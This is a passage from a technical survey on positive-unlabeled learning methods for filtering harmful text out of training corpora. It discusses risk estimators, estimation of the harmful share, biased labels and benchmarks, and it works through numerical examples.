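We assume the memorizing network flags no new documents, which would make it useless as a filter. If the penalties have no upper limit, its estimated risk could fall indefinitely.

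In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017), Kiryo, Niu and colleagues trained a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labeled positives and 59,900 unlabeled images. The unbiased risk estimate on the training data fell below zero, while the error on test data stopped improving and then rose.

Their solution is to stop the estimated penalty on harmless documents from falling below zero:

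R̃(f) = αE_p[ℓ(f,+1)] + max{0, E_u[ℓ(f,−1)] − αE_p[ℓ(f,−1)]}.

Training proceeds in small batches. If the second part is positive in a batch, the network takes an ordinary step that lowers the total. If it is negative, the network takes a step that raises that part, which partly undoes the memorization. The corrected estimate is slightly too high on average, but Kiryo and colleagues prove that for a fixed classifier this bias shrinks exponentially as the sample sizes grow.

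On four standard datasets with 1,000 labeled positives each, the unbiased method always overfitted, and the correction prevented this. The corrected method also beat ordinary supervised training with a few hundred labeled negatives on three datasets and matched it on the fourth, a collection of newsgroup posts. Positives made up 40 to 50% of the data in every test. When the researchers deliberately set α up to 20% too high or too low, underestimates did more harm than overestimates, and a slight overestimate sometimes gave the best result.

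The correction removes the reward for going below zero, but the memorizing network in the table would still score zero, the same as a perfect classifier. In *Balancing Positive and Negative Classification Error Rates in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Li, Dai and colleagues find that the estimated penalty on harmless documents still drifts toward zero during training, which leaves the error rates of the two classes unbalanced. They set a higher floor, equal to the estimated penalty on positives, and report better accuracy and more stable training.

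Balanced error rates are a questionable goal for a corpus filter, though. In a corpus of 10 million documents, 1% of them harmful, a filter that missed 5% of the harmful documents and removed 5% of the harmless ones would delete 495,000 harmless documents to catch 95,000 harmful ones.

### Selecting reliable negatives

The other main family of methods first looks for unlabeled documents that are almost certainly harmless, then trains an ordinary classifier on those and the labeled positives. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (Zavitsanos and Paliouras, 2026) describes several ways to find them. One early technique hides some labeled positives in the unlabeled pool as "spies", trains a simple classifier with the whole pool as negatives, and treats documents that score lower than the spies as reliable negatives. Other methods compare each document with the average labeled and average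 unlabeled document, or group similar documents and take negatives from the groups farthest from the positives.

To apply the spy technique to the example corpus, the developer hides 100 of the 1,000 labeled documents in the pool and sets the cutoff at the score that 95 of them exceed. About 5% of the harmful documents in the pool, or 5,000, fall below the cutoff. If 80% of the harmless documents do too, the selected set contains about 7.9 million documents, of which 0.06% are harmful, down from an already low 1% in the original pool.

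The selection also leaves out the 2 million harmless documents that most resemble harmful ones. These probably include most of the news reports about violence and the medical pages that a filter is likely to remove by mistake. A classifier that is never trained on them as negatives is unlikely to learn the difference. Some methods add them back in later rounds, but they rely on the earlier round's classifier to identify which ones are harmless.

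Selection works best with many labeled examples. Zavitsanos and Paliouras point out that good spies, averages and groups require enough labeled examples, which developers often lack when positives are rare.

### When only 1% of the pool is harmful

If 1% of the unlabeled pool is unsafe (α = 1%), treating the whole pool as harmless mislabels only that 1%, so PU methods have little to correct. The effect of those errors depends on how heavily training weights the labeled documents.

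If every document has equal weight, the harmful documents in the pool far outweigh the labeled ones. With 1,000 labels in the example corpus, training would treat 99 out of every 100 harmful documents as harmless, so a classifier would lose almost nothing by ignoring the labels. If the labeled set and the pool instead have equal total weight, the labeled documents outweigh the pool's harmful documents by 100 to 1. The mislabeled documents then reduce the ideal score of a certainly harmful document from 100% to 99%, as in the first table of this section.

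The unbiased and non-negative risks don't provide this balance, because they multiply the penalty on labeled documents by α. Su, Chen and Xu (2021), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning from Imbalanced Data*, point out that making extra copies of the positives doesn't help either, since the formula averages over them before multiplying by α. They derive the risk for an imaginary corpus with the same two kinds of text but a harmful share of π′, usually 50%:

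R′(f) = π′E_p[ℓ(f,+1)] + [(1 − π′)/(1 − α)] · (E_u[ℓ(f,−1)] − αE_p[ℓ(f,−1)]).

With π′ at 50% and α at 1%, the penalty for failing to flag labeled documents has a weight of 50%, while the correction for harmful documents in the unlabeled pool has a weight of only 0.5%. A developer who left out the correction and trained a classifier to separate labeled from unlabeled documents, with equal weight on each group, would therefore minimize nearly the same quantity.

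Su and colleagues tested the method on ten image tasks, each with a different object type as the positive class, 1,000 labeled positives and an α of about 10%. On most tasks, it had the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, among the methods tested without extra labeled data. Part of the improvement may come from a lower cutoff, because an ideal classifier for the balanced corpus flags every document whose probability of harm in the real corpus exceeds α. At α = 1%, that cutoff would remove far too much, so the developer would still have to choose a stricter one.

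Zavitsanos and Paliouras address a different problem, that easy documents dominate training. They replace the usual penalty in the non-negative risk with the focal loss, which gives less weight to documents the classifier already gets right. At their setting, the focal loss multiplies the usual penalty by 0.001 when the classifier gives a document's correct class a 90% probability, and by 0.125 when it gives 50%. They acknowledge that the resulting estimate may not converge to the true error rate, though it can still lead to the best yes-or-no decisions.

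They compared methods on 14 datasets in which 1 to 14% of items were positive. The data were tables of numerical features, not text. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A random ranking would score about 0.06 on average. When a quarter of the positives had labels, chosen at random, versions built on decision trees scored as follows:

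| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Pool treated as negative | 0.22 |
| Unbiased risk | 0.37 |
| Non-negative risk | 0.43 |
| Removing suspicious items from the pool, then ordinary training | 0.46 |
| Focal version of the non-negative risk | 0.52 |
| All true labels | 0.65 |

These results seem to contradict the argument that the correction matters little when positives are rare, but the comparison can't separate the effect of how hidden positives are treated from the effect of weighting. The simple method in the first row used default settings, and no version of it with extra weight on the labeled positives was tested. The datasets were also tiny, and the one with the rarest positives had only about 35 of them for training, about nine of them labeled. The choice of model mattered even more than the choice of risk, as small neural networks scored only 0.12 or 0.13 with any of the PU risks.

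A second experiment in the study isolates the effect better. The task was to find misstatements in 47,086 annual financial reports, about 1% of which contain one. The researchers hid about 40% of the positive labels in the training data to imitate delays in detection. They then compared two versions of an existing neural network, each allowed to flag as many reports as there were misstatements. The version that treated unlabeled reports as negative, with a weighted focal loss, found 17.6% of the misstatements, and the version with the PU form of that loss found 19.1%. This gain of 1.5 percentage points is much smaller than the gaps in the table, which fits the view that a PU correction adds little once the weights are sensible.

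The tests on 14 datasets also included wrong values of α, from a quarter of the true value to four times the true value. The rankings changed little, although severe underestimates did the most damage. This is consistent with the theory, because the area under the precision-recall curve depends only on the order of the items. An error of that size in α would still lead to a poor threshold or a wrong estimate of the filter's precision.

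A better risk formula also doesn't remove chance variation. A training batch of 1,000 pool documents contains 10 harmful ones on average but can easily contain 7 or 13. The non-negative correction checks each batch separately, so chance will sometimes trigger it instead of memorization. Larger batches reduce this variation but don't add labeled documents. If a type of harmful text makes up 0.2% of the harmful class, a set of 1,000 labeled documents contains about two examples of it.

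Developers also need a way to compare rankings without true labels. *Improving Positive Unlabeled Learning* (Jiang, Li et al., 2020) proposes estimating the area under the lift curve, which plots recall against the share of the pool removed. Developers can measure both quantities without knowing α.

### How many documents are enough?

Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, compared the guarantees for PU learning with those for ordinary supervised learning. Both guarantees limit the excess risk, meaning how much worse the trained classifier is than the best one of its type. With n_p labeled positives, n_u pool documents and n_n labeled negatives, the limits are

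PU learning: F · (2α/√n_p + 1/√n_u)

supervised learning: F · (α/√n_p + (1 − α)/√n_n),

where F is the same number in both and grows with the flexibility of the classifier. The PU limit is therefore lower if

α/√n_p + 1/√n_u < (1 − α)/√n_n.

In the example, α is 1%, n_p is 1,000 and n_u is 10 million. Each term on the left is about 0.00032, so the condition holds unless the developer has at least 2.45 million labeled harmless documents. If the developer trains on only 100,000 pool documents, that threshold falls to about 81,000. When 99% of the pool is harmless, a random pool document is nearly as useful as a labeled harmless one, and pool documents cost almost nothing to collect.

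The comparison assumes SCAR and a known α, and it uses upper bounds on error, which may both be far above the actual errors. It applies only to fairly simple classifiers, such as linear ones with bounded weights. It also assumes that the labeled negatives are a random sample of harmless text. A few thousand well-chosen negatives, such as news reports and medical pages that resemble harmful text, could help much more than the formula implies.

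The limit is also not very reassuring. At 95% confidence, F is at least 3 before accounting for the classifier's flexibility, which makes the PU limit about 0.28%. If flexibility raises F above 10.5, the limit exceeds 1%, the error rate of a filter that removes nothing.

Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Examples: Finite Size Sample Bounds*, study learning when α is unknown. Their results depend on the VC dimension d, a measure of how flexible a type of classifier is, which is 769 for linear classifiers with 768 features. If some classifier of the chosen type makes no mistakes, a learner can reach an error rate of ε with roughly d/ε labeled positives and d/ε pool documents, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The learner doesn't need α because it can use the rule from 2002 of flagging as few pool documents as possible while catching every labeled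 positive. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can achieve this error rate with substantially fewer positives.

For an error rate of 0.1%, d/ε is 769,000 labeled documents. That figure is a worst case over all possible shares of harmful documents, and the number is lower when harmful documents are rare. At α = 1%, missing 10% of harmful documents adds only 0.1% to the error rate, so 10% can replace 0.1% as ε in the formula, which gives about 7,690 labels. This is still well above the 1,000 in the example, but a classifier may do much better than its worst-case guarantee.

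If every classifier of the chosen type makes some mistakes, as is likely with real text, the data requirement rises to about d/ε² even when α is known. When α is unknown, no amount of data can guarantee an error rate close to the best possible. A method can guarantee an error rate within a factor of max(α, 1 − α)/min(α, 1 − α) of the best, and Mansouri and Ben-David prove that no method can improve on this factor.

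The factor is 1 at α = 50%, which leaves the guarantee no weaker, but it rises to 99 at α = 1%. In that case, if the best available classifier had an error rate of 0.1%, the guarantee would be an error rate of at most 9.9%, far worse than removing nothing. The guarantee would be useful only if the best classifier made fewer than about 1,000 mistakes in the whole corpus. This result is compatible with the correct ranking under SCAR because it concerns yes-or-no decisions by a limited type of classifier. To minimize total mistakes, such a classifier has to balance missing harmful text against removing harmless text, and the right balance depends on α.

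### Low error and low recall

Most of these guarantees concern the overall error rate, which counts every mistake equally. In the example corpus, very different filters can have an error rate of exactly 1%:

| Harmful documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 0% | – |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 90,000 | 90% | 50% |

If a share α of the documents is harmful, a filter with an error rate of ε misses at most a share ε/α of the harmful ones. An error rate of 1% therefore guarantees at least 98% recall when α = 50%, but allows a recall of zero when α = 1%. In a corpus of 10 million documents, even an error rate of 0.28% could mean 28,000 missed harmful documents.

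Measuring recall on held-back labels is more informative and doesn't require limiting the classifier's flexibility. If the filter catches 180 of 200 representative documents, recall is 90%, give or take about 4 percentage points.

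## When the labeled examples do not represent all harmful content

Held-back labels measure recall only for the kinds of harm they include. If those 200 documents were all hate speech, a filter could catch 180 of them and leave every fraud instruction in the corpus. The SCAR assumption rules this out, but few collections of harmful examples are random samples. For instance, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) note in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* that public blocklists in computer security tend to contain widely known types of malicious data.

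### Four kinds of unrepresentative labels

Bekker and Davis describe labeling bias with a propensity score e(x), the probability that a harmful document x has a label. The labeled documents then follow the distribution

p_l(x) = p_p(x) · e(x)/c,

where c is the average propensity of all harmful documents. Under SCAR, e(x) equals c for every document, so p_l and p_p are the same. The weaker "selected at random" (SAR) assumption lets e(x) vary with the document's observed features. If the labels come from a separate source, only the ratio e(x)/c has a clear meaning, which is how over-represented a type of document is among the labels.

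Labels can fail to represent harmful text in at least four ways:

- **Missing subclass.** The developer has examples of hate speech and none of fraud instructions, so e(x) is zero for all fraud.
- **Wrong proportions.** Both subclasses have labels, but 900 of the 1,000 are hate speech, when a representative set would have about 600.
- **Obvious cases only.** Reviewers label explicit threats and pass over coded or borderline ones.
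- **Change over time.** The labels were a fair sample when someone collected them, but harmful text has changed since.

### Underestimating the harmful share

For wrong proportions and missing subclasses, we can calculate the effect on α exactly in a simple case. Suppose the subclasses overlap neither each other nor harmless text, and the labels within each subclass are representative of it. Subclass k makes up a share α_k of the pool and a share λ_k of the labels. The ratio p_u(x)/p_l(x) is then α_k/λ_k for every document in the subclass. Most estimators of α look for the smallest such ratio, so with unlimited data they return

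κ = min α_k/λ_k,

where the minimum covers all subclasses that have labels.

This value never exceeds α. If we average the ratios, weighting each by λ_k, the result is the total pool share of the labeled subclasses, which is at most α, and the smallest ratio can't be larger than the average. The two are equal only if every subclass has the right share of the labels. In the example corpus, where 0.6% of documents are hate speech and 0.4% are fraud instructions, the formula gives:

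| Labels | Hate speech ratio | Fraud ratio | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% hate, 40% fraud | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 90% hate, 10% fraud | 0.67% | 4% | 0.67% |
| Hate only | 0.6% | – | 0.6% |
| 54% hate, 36% fraud, 10% a kind absent from the corpus | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0% |

The last row could describe a developer who reuses a moderation dataset that includes abusive chat messages, although the corpus contains only web pages. The chat messages make up a tenth of the labels and none of the pool, so their ratio is zero. With limited data, an estimator may not reach the minimum. For example, the best-bin method's penalty for small groups could lead it to treat all the harmful documents as one group and return about 1% in the second and fourth rows. More data would then make the estimate worse by moving it closer to the minimum.

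An underestimate of α makes a filter look worse than it is. For the filter from the introduction, using 0.67% instead of 1% lowers the calculated precision from 48% to 32%. Overlap with harmless text raises the estimate of α, so the two errors can cancel. If 30,000 harmless documents were indistinguishable from the 60,000 documents of hate speech, the second row's hate speech ratio would be 0.9%/90% = 1%, and the estimate would be correct by accident.

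*Class Prior Estimation with Biased Positives and Unlabeled Examples* (Jain, Delano and colleagues, 2020) corrects for unequal representation by clustering the data into smaller problems, each with representative labels. In the simple case above, a developer using this method would estimate 0.6% for hate speech and 0.4% for fraud and add them. However, the method's accuracy depends on how good the clusters are, and irreducibility must hold in each cluster, not just for the harmful class as a whole.

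### How the ranking can fail

If harmful and harmless text don't overlap, skewed labels affect the ranking less than they affect the estimate of α. Every harmful document from a labeled subclass then has a density ratio above zero and every harmless document has a ratio of zero, so an ideal classifier still ranks those harmful documents above the harmless ones.

The order can change when harmful and harmless documents overlap. Suppose the 40,000 fraud instructions are indistinguishable from 200,000 harmless warnings that describe the same scams in the same words. A document from this group has a 17% chance of being harmful. Suppose also that 5% of the hate speech, or 3,000 documents, resembles 30,000 harmless documents. A document from that group has a 9% chance of being harmful. The other 57,000 hate speech documents are unmistakable.

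The density ratios depend on how the labels are divided:

| Group | Documents | Probability of harm | Ratio with 60/40 labels | Ratio with 90/10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear hate speech | 57,000 | 100% | 100 | 150 |
| Fraud instructions and warnings | 240,000 | 17% | 16.7 | 4.2 |
| Ambiguous hate speech | 33,000 | 9% | 9.1 | 13.6 |

With representative labels, the fraud group ranks above the ambiguous hate speech, as it should. With 90/10 labels, the order reverses. The reason is that the density ratio is now

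p_l(x)/p_u(x) = [P(harmful | x)/α] · [e(x)/c].

The second factor is 90/60 = 1.5 for hate speech and 10/40 = 0.25 for fraud. A document that resembles fraud therefore ranks above one that resembles hate speech only if it is more than six times as likely to be harmful.

The developer would not be able to detect the mistake from their own measurements. Suppose they set the threshold to catch 90% of held-back labels. Clear hate speech makes up 85.5% of the labels and ambiguous hate speech another 4.5%, so the filter removes exactly these two groups. Measured recall is 90%, but true recall is only 60%, and all 40,000 fraud instructions stay in the corpus.

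### Labels limited to obvious cases

Labeling that favors obvious cases harms the ranking less than labeling that favors one subclass. Bekker and Davis discuss an assumption called the probabilistic gap, under which e(x) rises with the probability that a document is harmful. A document's chance of being labeled is e(x) · P(harmful | x). If both factors rise together, their product does too, so ranking documents by their chance of being labeled still orders them by their probability of being harmful.

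*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias* (Kato, Teshima and Honda, 2019) uses a slightly more general assumption, called the invariance of order. This means that one document is at least as likely to be harmful as another exactly when it is at least as likely to be labeled. The algorithm learns a score that preserves this order, and the user sets a threshold for the score separately.

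An order-preserving bias still distorts the estimate of α. If half of the harmful text were explicit and had 80% of the labels, and neither half overlapped with harmless text, κ would be 0.5%/80%, or about 0.63%, below the true α of 1%. Recall on held-back labeled examples would also be too high, because most of them would be easy to catch.

The invariance of order fails in the fraud example, where the group with a 17% chance of harm has fewer labels per document than the group with a 9% chance. It can also fail within a subclass, because labeling depends on how obvious the harm is to reviewers. For example, a coded phrase that only extremists use may be certain evidence of hate speech, but reviewers who don't know the phrase won't label it.

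The method's test results are mixed. Kato and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier PU methods on various real datasets. In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020) imitated the method's intended conditions on three image datasets by labeling only the positives that a trained network classified with the most confidence. The method did worse than the ordinary non-negative method on all three, with an error rate of 15.9% against 8.8% on handwritten digits. Hammoudeh and Lowd conclude that the bias in this labeling was probably mild, in which case correcting it would help little.

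### Weighting labels by their propensity

If the developer knows how over-represented each type of document is, they can reverse the bias. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) introduced the SAR assumption and a weighting method. A labeled document with propensity e represents about 1/e harmful documents, 1/e − 1 of them unlabeled. The method counts the labeled document 1/e times as harmful and subtracts 1/e − 1 copies of it from the harmless examples, because training would otherwise treat its unlabeled counterparts as harmless.

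Suppose reviewers found the 900 hate speech labels and the 100 fraud labels inside the example corpus. The propensities are 900/60,000 = 1.5% and 100/40,000 = 0.25%. Each hate speech label therefore counts as about 67 documents and each fraud label as 400, which gives the correct totals of 60,000 and 40,000. These weights also restore the density ratios of 16.7 and 9.1, and therefore the correct ranking. If the developer needs only the ranking, it is enough to know that a fraud label should count six times as much as a hate speech label.

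The correction increases random error because it gives a few labels much of the weight. In the example, 100 fraud documents carry 40% of the total weight, and by a standard formula the 1,000 weighted labels are about as informative as 500 representative ones. Bekker and colleagues' error bound for known propensities doesn't account for this because it uses the largest unweighted penalty for a single document, which the weights can multiply by 400.

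In practice, developers rarely know the propensities, and the data don't determine them without further assumptions. The fraud group in the ranking example has 100 labels among 240,000 documents. We would expect about that many labels if 17% of the documents were harmful and 0.25% of those were labeled, or if 2.8% were harmful and 1.5% of those were labeled.

Bekker and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the propensity depends on only some of a document's features. If labeling depended only on which website a document came from, for example, SCAR would hold within each site. The developer could then divide the corpus by site and use ordinary PU methods in each part. This breaks down when the relevant features are continuous or numerous, and each part has fewer labels than the whole. Their practical method, SAR-EM, avoids the division by fitting a classifier and a propensity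 model together. It alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate how likely each unlabeled document is to be harmful, given both current models. A document that the classifier rates at f has probability f(1 − e)/(1 − fe), because the lack of a label is some evidence that it is harmless.
2. Refit both models using these probabilities as weights.

They tested SAR-EM on eight datasets, including newsgroup posts, and specified which features governed labeling. It ranked items significantly better than two methods that assume SCAR and than treating the unlabeled pool as negative. They also describe its propensity estimates as very accurate, with a mean squared error below 0.1 on all but one dataset. That is a weak standard, because the true propensities lay between 0.2 and 0.8, so always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.09. Many of the errors were close to zero, however.

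The high propensities also made the problem easier than corpus filtering. A missing label lowers the probability that a document is harmful from 50% to 17% when e is 80%, but only to 49.7% when e is 1%. At 1%, the method learns almost nothing from missing labels.

Wang, Chen and colleagues' *PUe* (2026) adapts this weighting to neural networks. It divides the weights by their total, so the errors cancel if, for example, every estimated propensity is half its true value. It uses the weighted labels in the unbiased or non-negative risk and takes α as a separate input. With the non-negative risk, the weighting raised accuracy from 87.8% to 92.5% on handwritten digits, but only from 69.2% to 69.4% on Alzheimer's data.

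PUe estimates propensities poorly when the classes overlap. It trains a network to tell labeled from unlabeled documents, which estimates the chance that any document of a given type is labeled, whereas the propensity is the chance that a *harmful* document of that type is labeled. The two chances are equal for unmistakable harm, but for the fraud group the first is 0.04% and the second is 0.25%. If the network learned the first chance perfectly, the weights would give all three groups in the ranking example the same density ratio, which would remove the ranking. Handwritten digits rarely overlap, which may be part of why PUe does well on them.

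Kumagai and colleagues get the missing information by requiring a confidence score for each labeled document, ideally the probability that a document with its features is harmful. The propensity is the chance of having a label divided by this score. After the weighting, a document's density ratio is proportional to its confidence score, so the method in effect learns to predict that score for the rest of the pool. Scores in the right order lead to the right ranking even if they aren't accurate probabilities. They could come from averaging several reviewers' judgments or from a language model. For the fraud group, though, a score of 17% would have to reflect how many similar documents are harmless warnings, which reviewers who see only the labeled document may not know.

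Developers who do their own labeling can avoid much of this guesswork. *Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data* (Kato, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates labeling into two stages, seeing an item and then judging it. If developers use a keyword search to choose what reviewers see, they can record which documents it selected. Better still, reviewers could read a random 5% of documents that contain slurs and a random 0.5% of the others. The propensities would then be known if the reviewers' judgments were accurate. The documents they judged harmless could also serve as labeled negatives.

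### Harmful text that changes over time

Weighting can change the mix of the labeled examples, but it can't add examples of scams that appeared after the labels were collected. Old labels can also ruin the estimate of α. If a third of the labeled examples show a scam that no longer appears in the corpus, the subclass formula estimates α as zero.

*Covariate Shift Adaptation on Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Sakai and Shimizu, 2019) handles a limited kind of change, in which the mix of documents shifts but any given document remains as likely to be harmful as before. The method gives more weight to training documents of the types that have become more common. It requires the old data to contain every type of harmful document in the new data.

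Hammoudeh and Lowd drop that requirement. In their setting, the new harmful documents may have nothing in common with the labeled ones. The method needs three other things:

- a second unlabeled pool, so that there is one from the time of the labels and one from the present
- labels that represent the harmful text in the old pool
- harmless text with the same distribution in both pools.

It also needs the harmful share of each pool, though they describe a way to estimate the new one.

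Their two-step approach first uses the labels and the old pool to estimate how likely each old document is to be harmless. Weighting the old pool by these probabilities produces an approximate sample of harmless text. The second step trains a classifier on this sample and the new pool, which amounts to PU learning with the classes reversed. Documents that are common in the new pool but rare in the old harmless text receive high scores, regardless of topic. A third method, PURR, combines both steps in a single risk formula.

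They tested this on cases where the labeled and new positives had no subclass in common. In the text version, the labeled positives were newsgroup posts on computers and atheism, the new positives came from social and political groups, and the negatives were posts about hobbies and items for sale. The table shows error rates, with their three methods given as a range:

| Data | Their methods | Sakai and Shimizu | Non-negative risk | All new labels |
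|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 5.6–7.1% | 18.5% | 35.3% | 2.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 3.1–4.0% | 17.1% | 30.9% | 1.1% |
| Photographs | 11.2–14.9% | 33.1% | 47.5% | 7.7% |

These results are impressive for methods trained without labeled examples of the positives they had to find. However, positives made up about half of each new pool, and the negatives came from the same categories in both.

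A more realistic test used spam from 2005 as the labeled positives and email from 2007 as the new pool. The legitimate emails also differed, since many of the older ones came from the company Enron and many of the newer ones from a university. The three methods misclassified 25 to 33% of emails, depending on the method and the share of spam in the old pool, while the ordinary non-negative method misclassified about 41%. The supplement to *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* reports that the ordinary method's error rate is 2.1% when the test emails also come from 2005, and that a classifier trained on labeled 2007 emails has an error rate of 0.6%. The new methods therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost when the date and source of the emails changed.

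For a corpus with 1% harmful text, the first step is almost unnecessary, because the old pool is already 99% harmless. The second step is harder, because it can't distinguish new harm from new harmless subjects. New events, products and slang appear in web text all the time. If 2% of the harmless documents in a new 10-million-document pool were about subjects absent from the old one, that would be 198,000 documents, nearly twice the number of harmful ones. They would look as new to the classifier as a new type of fraud. *AUC Maximization under Positive Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues) studies ranking and also assumes that the negatives don't change, so its setting excludes these cases too.

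The comparison may still help reviewers choose what to read. A sudden increase in one type of document can lead them to a new scam, and they can add examples of it to the labeled set.

### A separate classifier for each subclass

If the main problem is wrong proportions, a developer could train one classifier on hate speech and another on fraud. The number of labels in each subclass would then no longer affect the ranking within it. The developer can set each classifier's threshold to catch 90% of its own held-back labels, and remove every document that either classifier flags. If the labels represent each subclass, overall recall is at least 90% whatever the proportions in the corpus. In the ranking example, this filter would catch 90% of the fraud instructions, but it would also have to remove about 90% of the harmless warnings, or 180,000 documents.

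Separate classifiers also let developers treat subclasses differently. A developer might accept many false positives to remove instructions for weapons, but far fewer to remove insults.

The drawback is that each classifier has less data. With 90/10 labels, only 100 documents are available for fraud. If the developer holds back 20 of them and the filter catches 18, measured recall is 90% but could easily be off by 13 percentage points, compared with 4 points for 200 held-out documents. False positives also accumulate, so ten classifiers that each remove 0.2% of harmless text could together remove up to 2%. Bekker and colleagues similarly object that dividing data by propensity prevents the separate models from learning from patterns common to all the parts. A single network with one output per subclass would avoid some of this loss, because the subclasses would share most of the network while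 keeping their own thresholds.

A developer who wants to combine the classifiers' scores into one ranking for all harm has to estimate at least the relative sizes of the subclasses, because the probability that a document is harmful is the sum, over the subclasses, of each classifier's density ratio multiplied by its subclass's share of the pool. Choosing thresholds by recall does not require these estimates.

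For a few broad subclasses with a hundred or more labels each, separate thresholds are probably worth the effort. Splitting hate speech into dozens of narrow types would leave too few labels to train or test most of the classifiers.

### Subclasses with no labels

None of these corrections helps with a subclass that has no labels and no features in common with the labeled ones. Propensity weighting, for example, weights each labeled example by 1/e(x), so it can't correct for missing fraud content if the developer has no fraud labels. For this reason, Kumagai and colleagues and most others who study biased labels assume that e(x) is above zero for essentially all positives.

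If the labeled examples contain only hate speech, the data are identical whether the developer considers fraud instructions harmful or harmless, so no method that uses only these data can give the right answer in both cases. Better training doesn't help, because an ideal classifier of labeled against unlabeled documents gives fraud instructions a density ratio of zero, the lowest possible score. A hate speech filter catches fraud only because its classifier is imperfect or cannot distinguish the two kinds of text.

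General-purpose text representations could help a classifier recognize fraud even if its only labeled examples are hate speech. These representations are lists of numbers that a language model, trained on large amounts of other text, computes for each document. They may capture properties such as hostility or deception that word counts miss. This would help only if hate speech and fraud share a property that most harmless text lacks, and if the classifier learns that property from hate speech alone. Slurs are much easier to learn, and a classifier that relies on them will miss fraud.

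Training on the pool also works against generalization, because it treats the unlabeled fraud as negative. This effect is weak when only 0.4% of the pool is fraud, and a simple classifier on a fixed representation may not be flexible enough to separate fraud from hate speech. A large network with enough data could learn to separate them.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's newsgroup experiments give some evidence. They represented each post with ELMo, an early language model trained on 5.5 billion tokens. The non-negative method had an error rate of 14.1% when the labels covered all four groups of positive topics, and 28.8% when they covered only two. The two missing groups contain six of the eleven positive newsgroups and about 30% of all the posts, so a classifier that missed every post in them and made no other mistakes would have had a similar error rate.

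This is a hard test, because posts about computers and posts about motorcycles have little in common except that the researchers labeled both positive. Different kinds of harmful text may be more alike, and current language models produce much richer representations than ELMo. A classifier will probably generalize best to new variations on a labeled subclass, such as a familiar scam that uses a new payment app. Very little of what it learns from hate speech could help it recognize toxin-making instructions written in the neutral style of a textbook.

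A developer with several labeled subclasses of harmful content can test whether the filter generalizes to unlabeled ones by leaving one subclass out of training and measuring how much of it the filter catches. If a filter trained without fraud labels catches only 5% of known fraud, it will probably miss most of any other subclass that differs as much from the labeled examples.

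## Benchmark tests and audits of what a filter misses

Leaving out a known subclass works as a test because the developer already knows the true labels. PU benchmarks also rely on known labels. Researchers take a fully labeled dataset, treat some of its classes as positive, keep the labels of a few positives and hide all other labels. They train a method on the result and score it on separate labeled test items.

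Because the researchers create the PU problem, they can fix α, choose which positives to label, either at random or with a known bias, and measure how each change affects the error rate. This design leaves out some features of web text. Every negative in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, belongs to one of a few types of object, so the pool can't contain an unfamiliar subject. The dataset's labels are also rarely disputed, whereas informed reviewers disagree about satire and medical text. And if the researchers hide labels at random, SCAR holds by construction.

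### PU-Bench

Benchmark results were long hard to compare because each paper built its PU data differently. In *PU-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 methods on 8 datasets under common rules, a total of 2,880 evaluations. They blame the earlier inconsistency for irreproducible findings and unsubstantiated performance claims. Papernotes' third-party summary of the study describes 20 configurations for each method and dataset, which vary the sampling setting, the fraction of positives that are labeled, and how those positives are chosen.

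In the main comparison, the labels are a random sample equivalent to a tenth of the positives. These are some of the accuracies that Papernotes lists:

| Method | Handwritten digits | Clothing images | Photographs | Alzheimer's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative risk | 94.9% | 96.7% | 85.3% | 65.8% |
| LBE-PU (models labeling bias) | 97.2% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 65.8% |
| Dist-PU (matches predictions to α) | 95.7% | 95.3% | 88.1% | 75.0% |
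| VAE-PU (generates artificial examples) | 76.6% | 61.3% | 49.2% | 50.4% |
| Supervised, with all true labels | 96.5% | 98.9% | 94.9% | 82.0% |

No method performs best on every dataset. LBE-PU outperforms supervised training on digits but scores 16 points below it on the Alzheimer's data. The simple non-negative risk often outperforms newer methods. The only text dataset Papernotes names is IMDb, which contains film reviews. Telling favorable reviews from unfavorable ones differs greatly from finding a rare kind of document among millions of unrelated ones, so even a high score on IMDb would be weak evidence that a method would work as a corpus filter.

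The benchmark also varies the labeled fraction of positives from 1% to 90%. Most methods stop improving before this fraction reaches 10%, although those that generate artificial examples behave erratically. This is fairly encouraging for developers with few labels, but the example corpus has only 1,000 labels for 100,000 harmful documents, or 1%, which is the bottom of the range.

Biased labeling makes every method worse. The benchmark has three biased schemes, which favor either the most obvious positives or the ones near the boundary between the classes. When only 5% of positives are labeled, LBE-PU and the order-preserving method of Kato, Teshima and Honda perform better than most. At 50%, good methods that assume SCAR can beat them. Corpus developers nearly always have labels for only a small share of the positives, so methods that allow for bias are worth trying. However, none of the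 three schemes leaves out a subclass of positives entirely, so the benchmark doesn't test the labeling failure that is more dangerous for a filter.

The benchmark is also easier than the real task because it treats α as known and saves the version of each model with the best macro-F1 on a validation set. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes, so calculating it properly requires labeled negatives.

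### Choosing settings without negatives

*Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers choose settings for PU methods. They usually choose a neural network's settings, such as the learning rate and the number of training rounds, by checking accuracy on a validation set. Many published PU methods used a validation set with true labels for both classes. Someone with only positives and an unlabeled pool doesn't have those labels, and any labeled negatives they did have could be used for training.

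They propose two substitutes. The first, proxy accuracy, is

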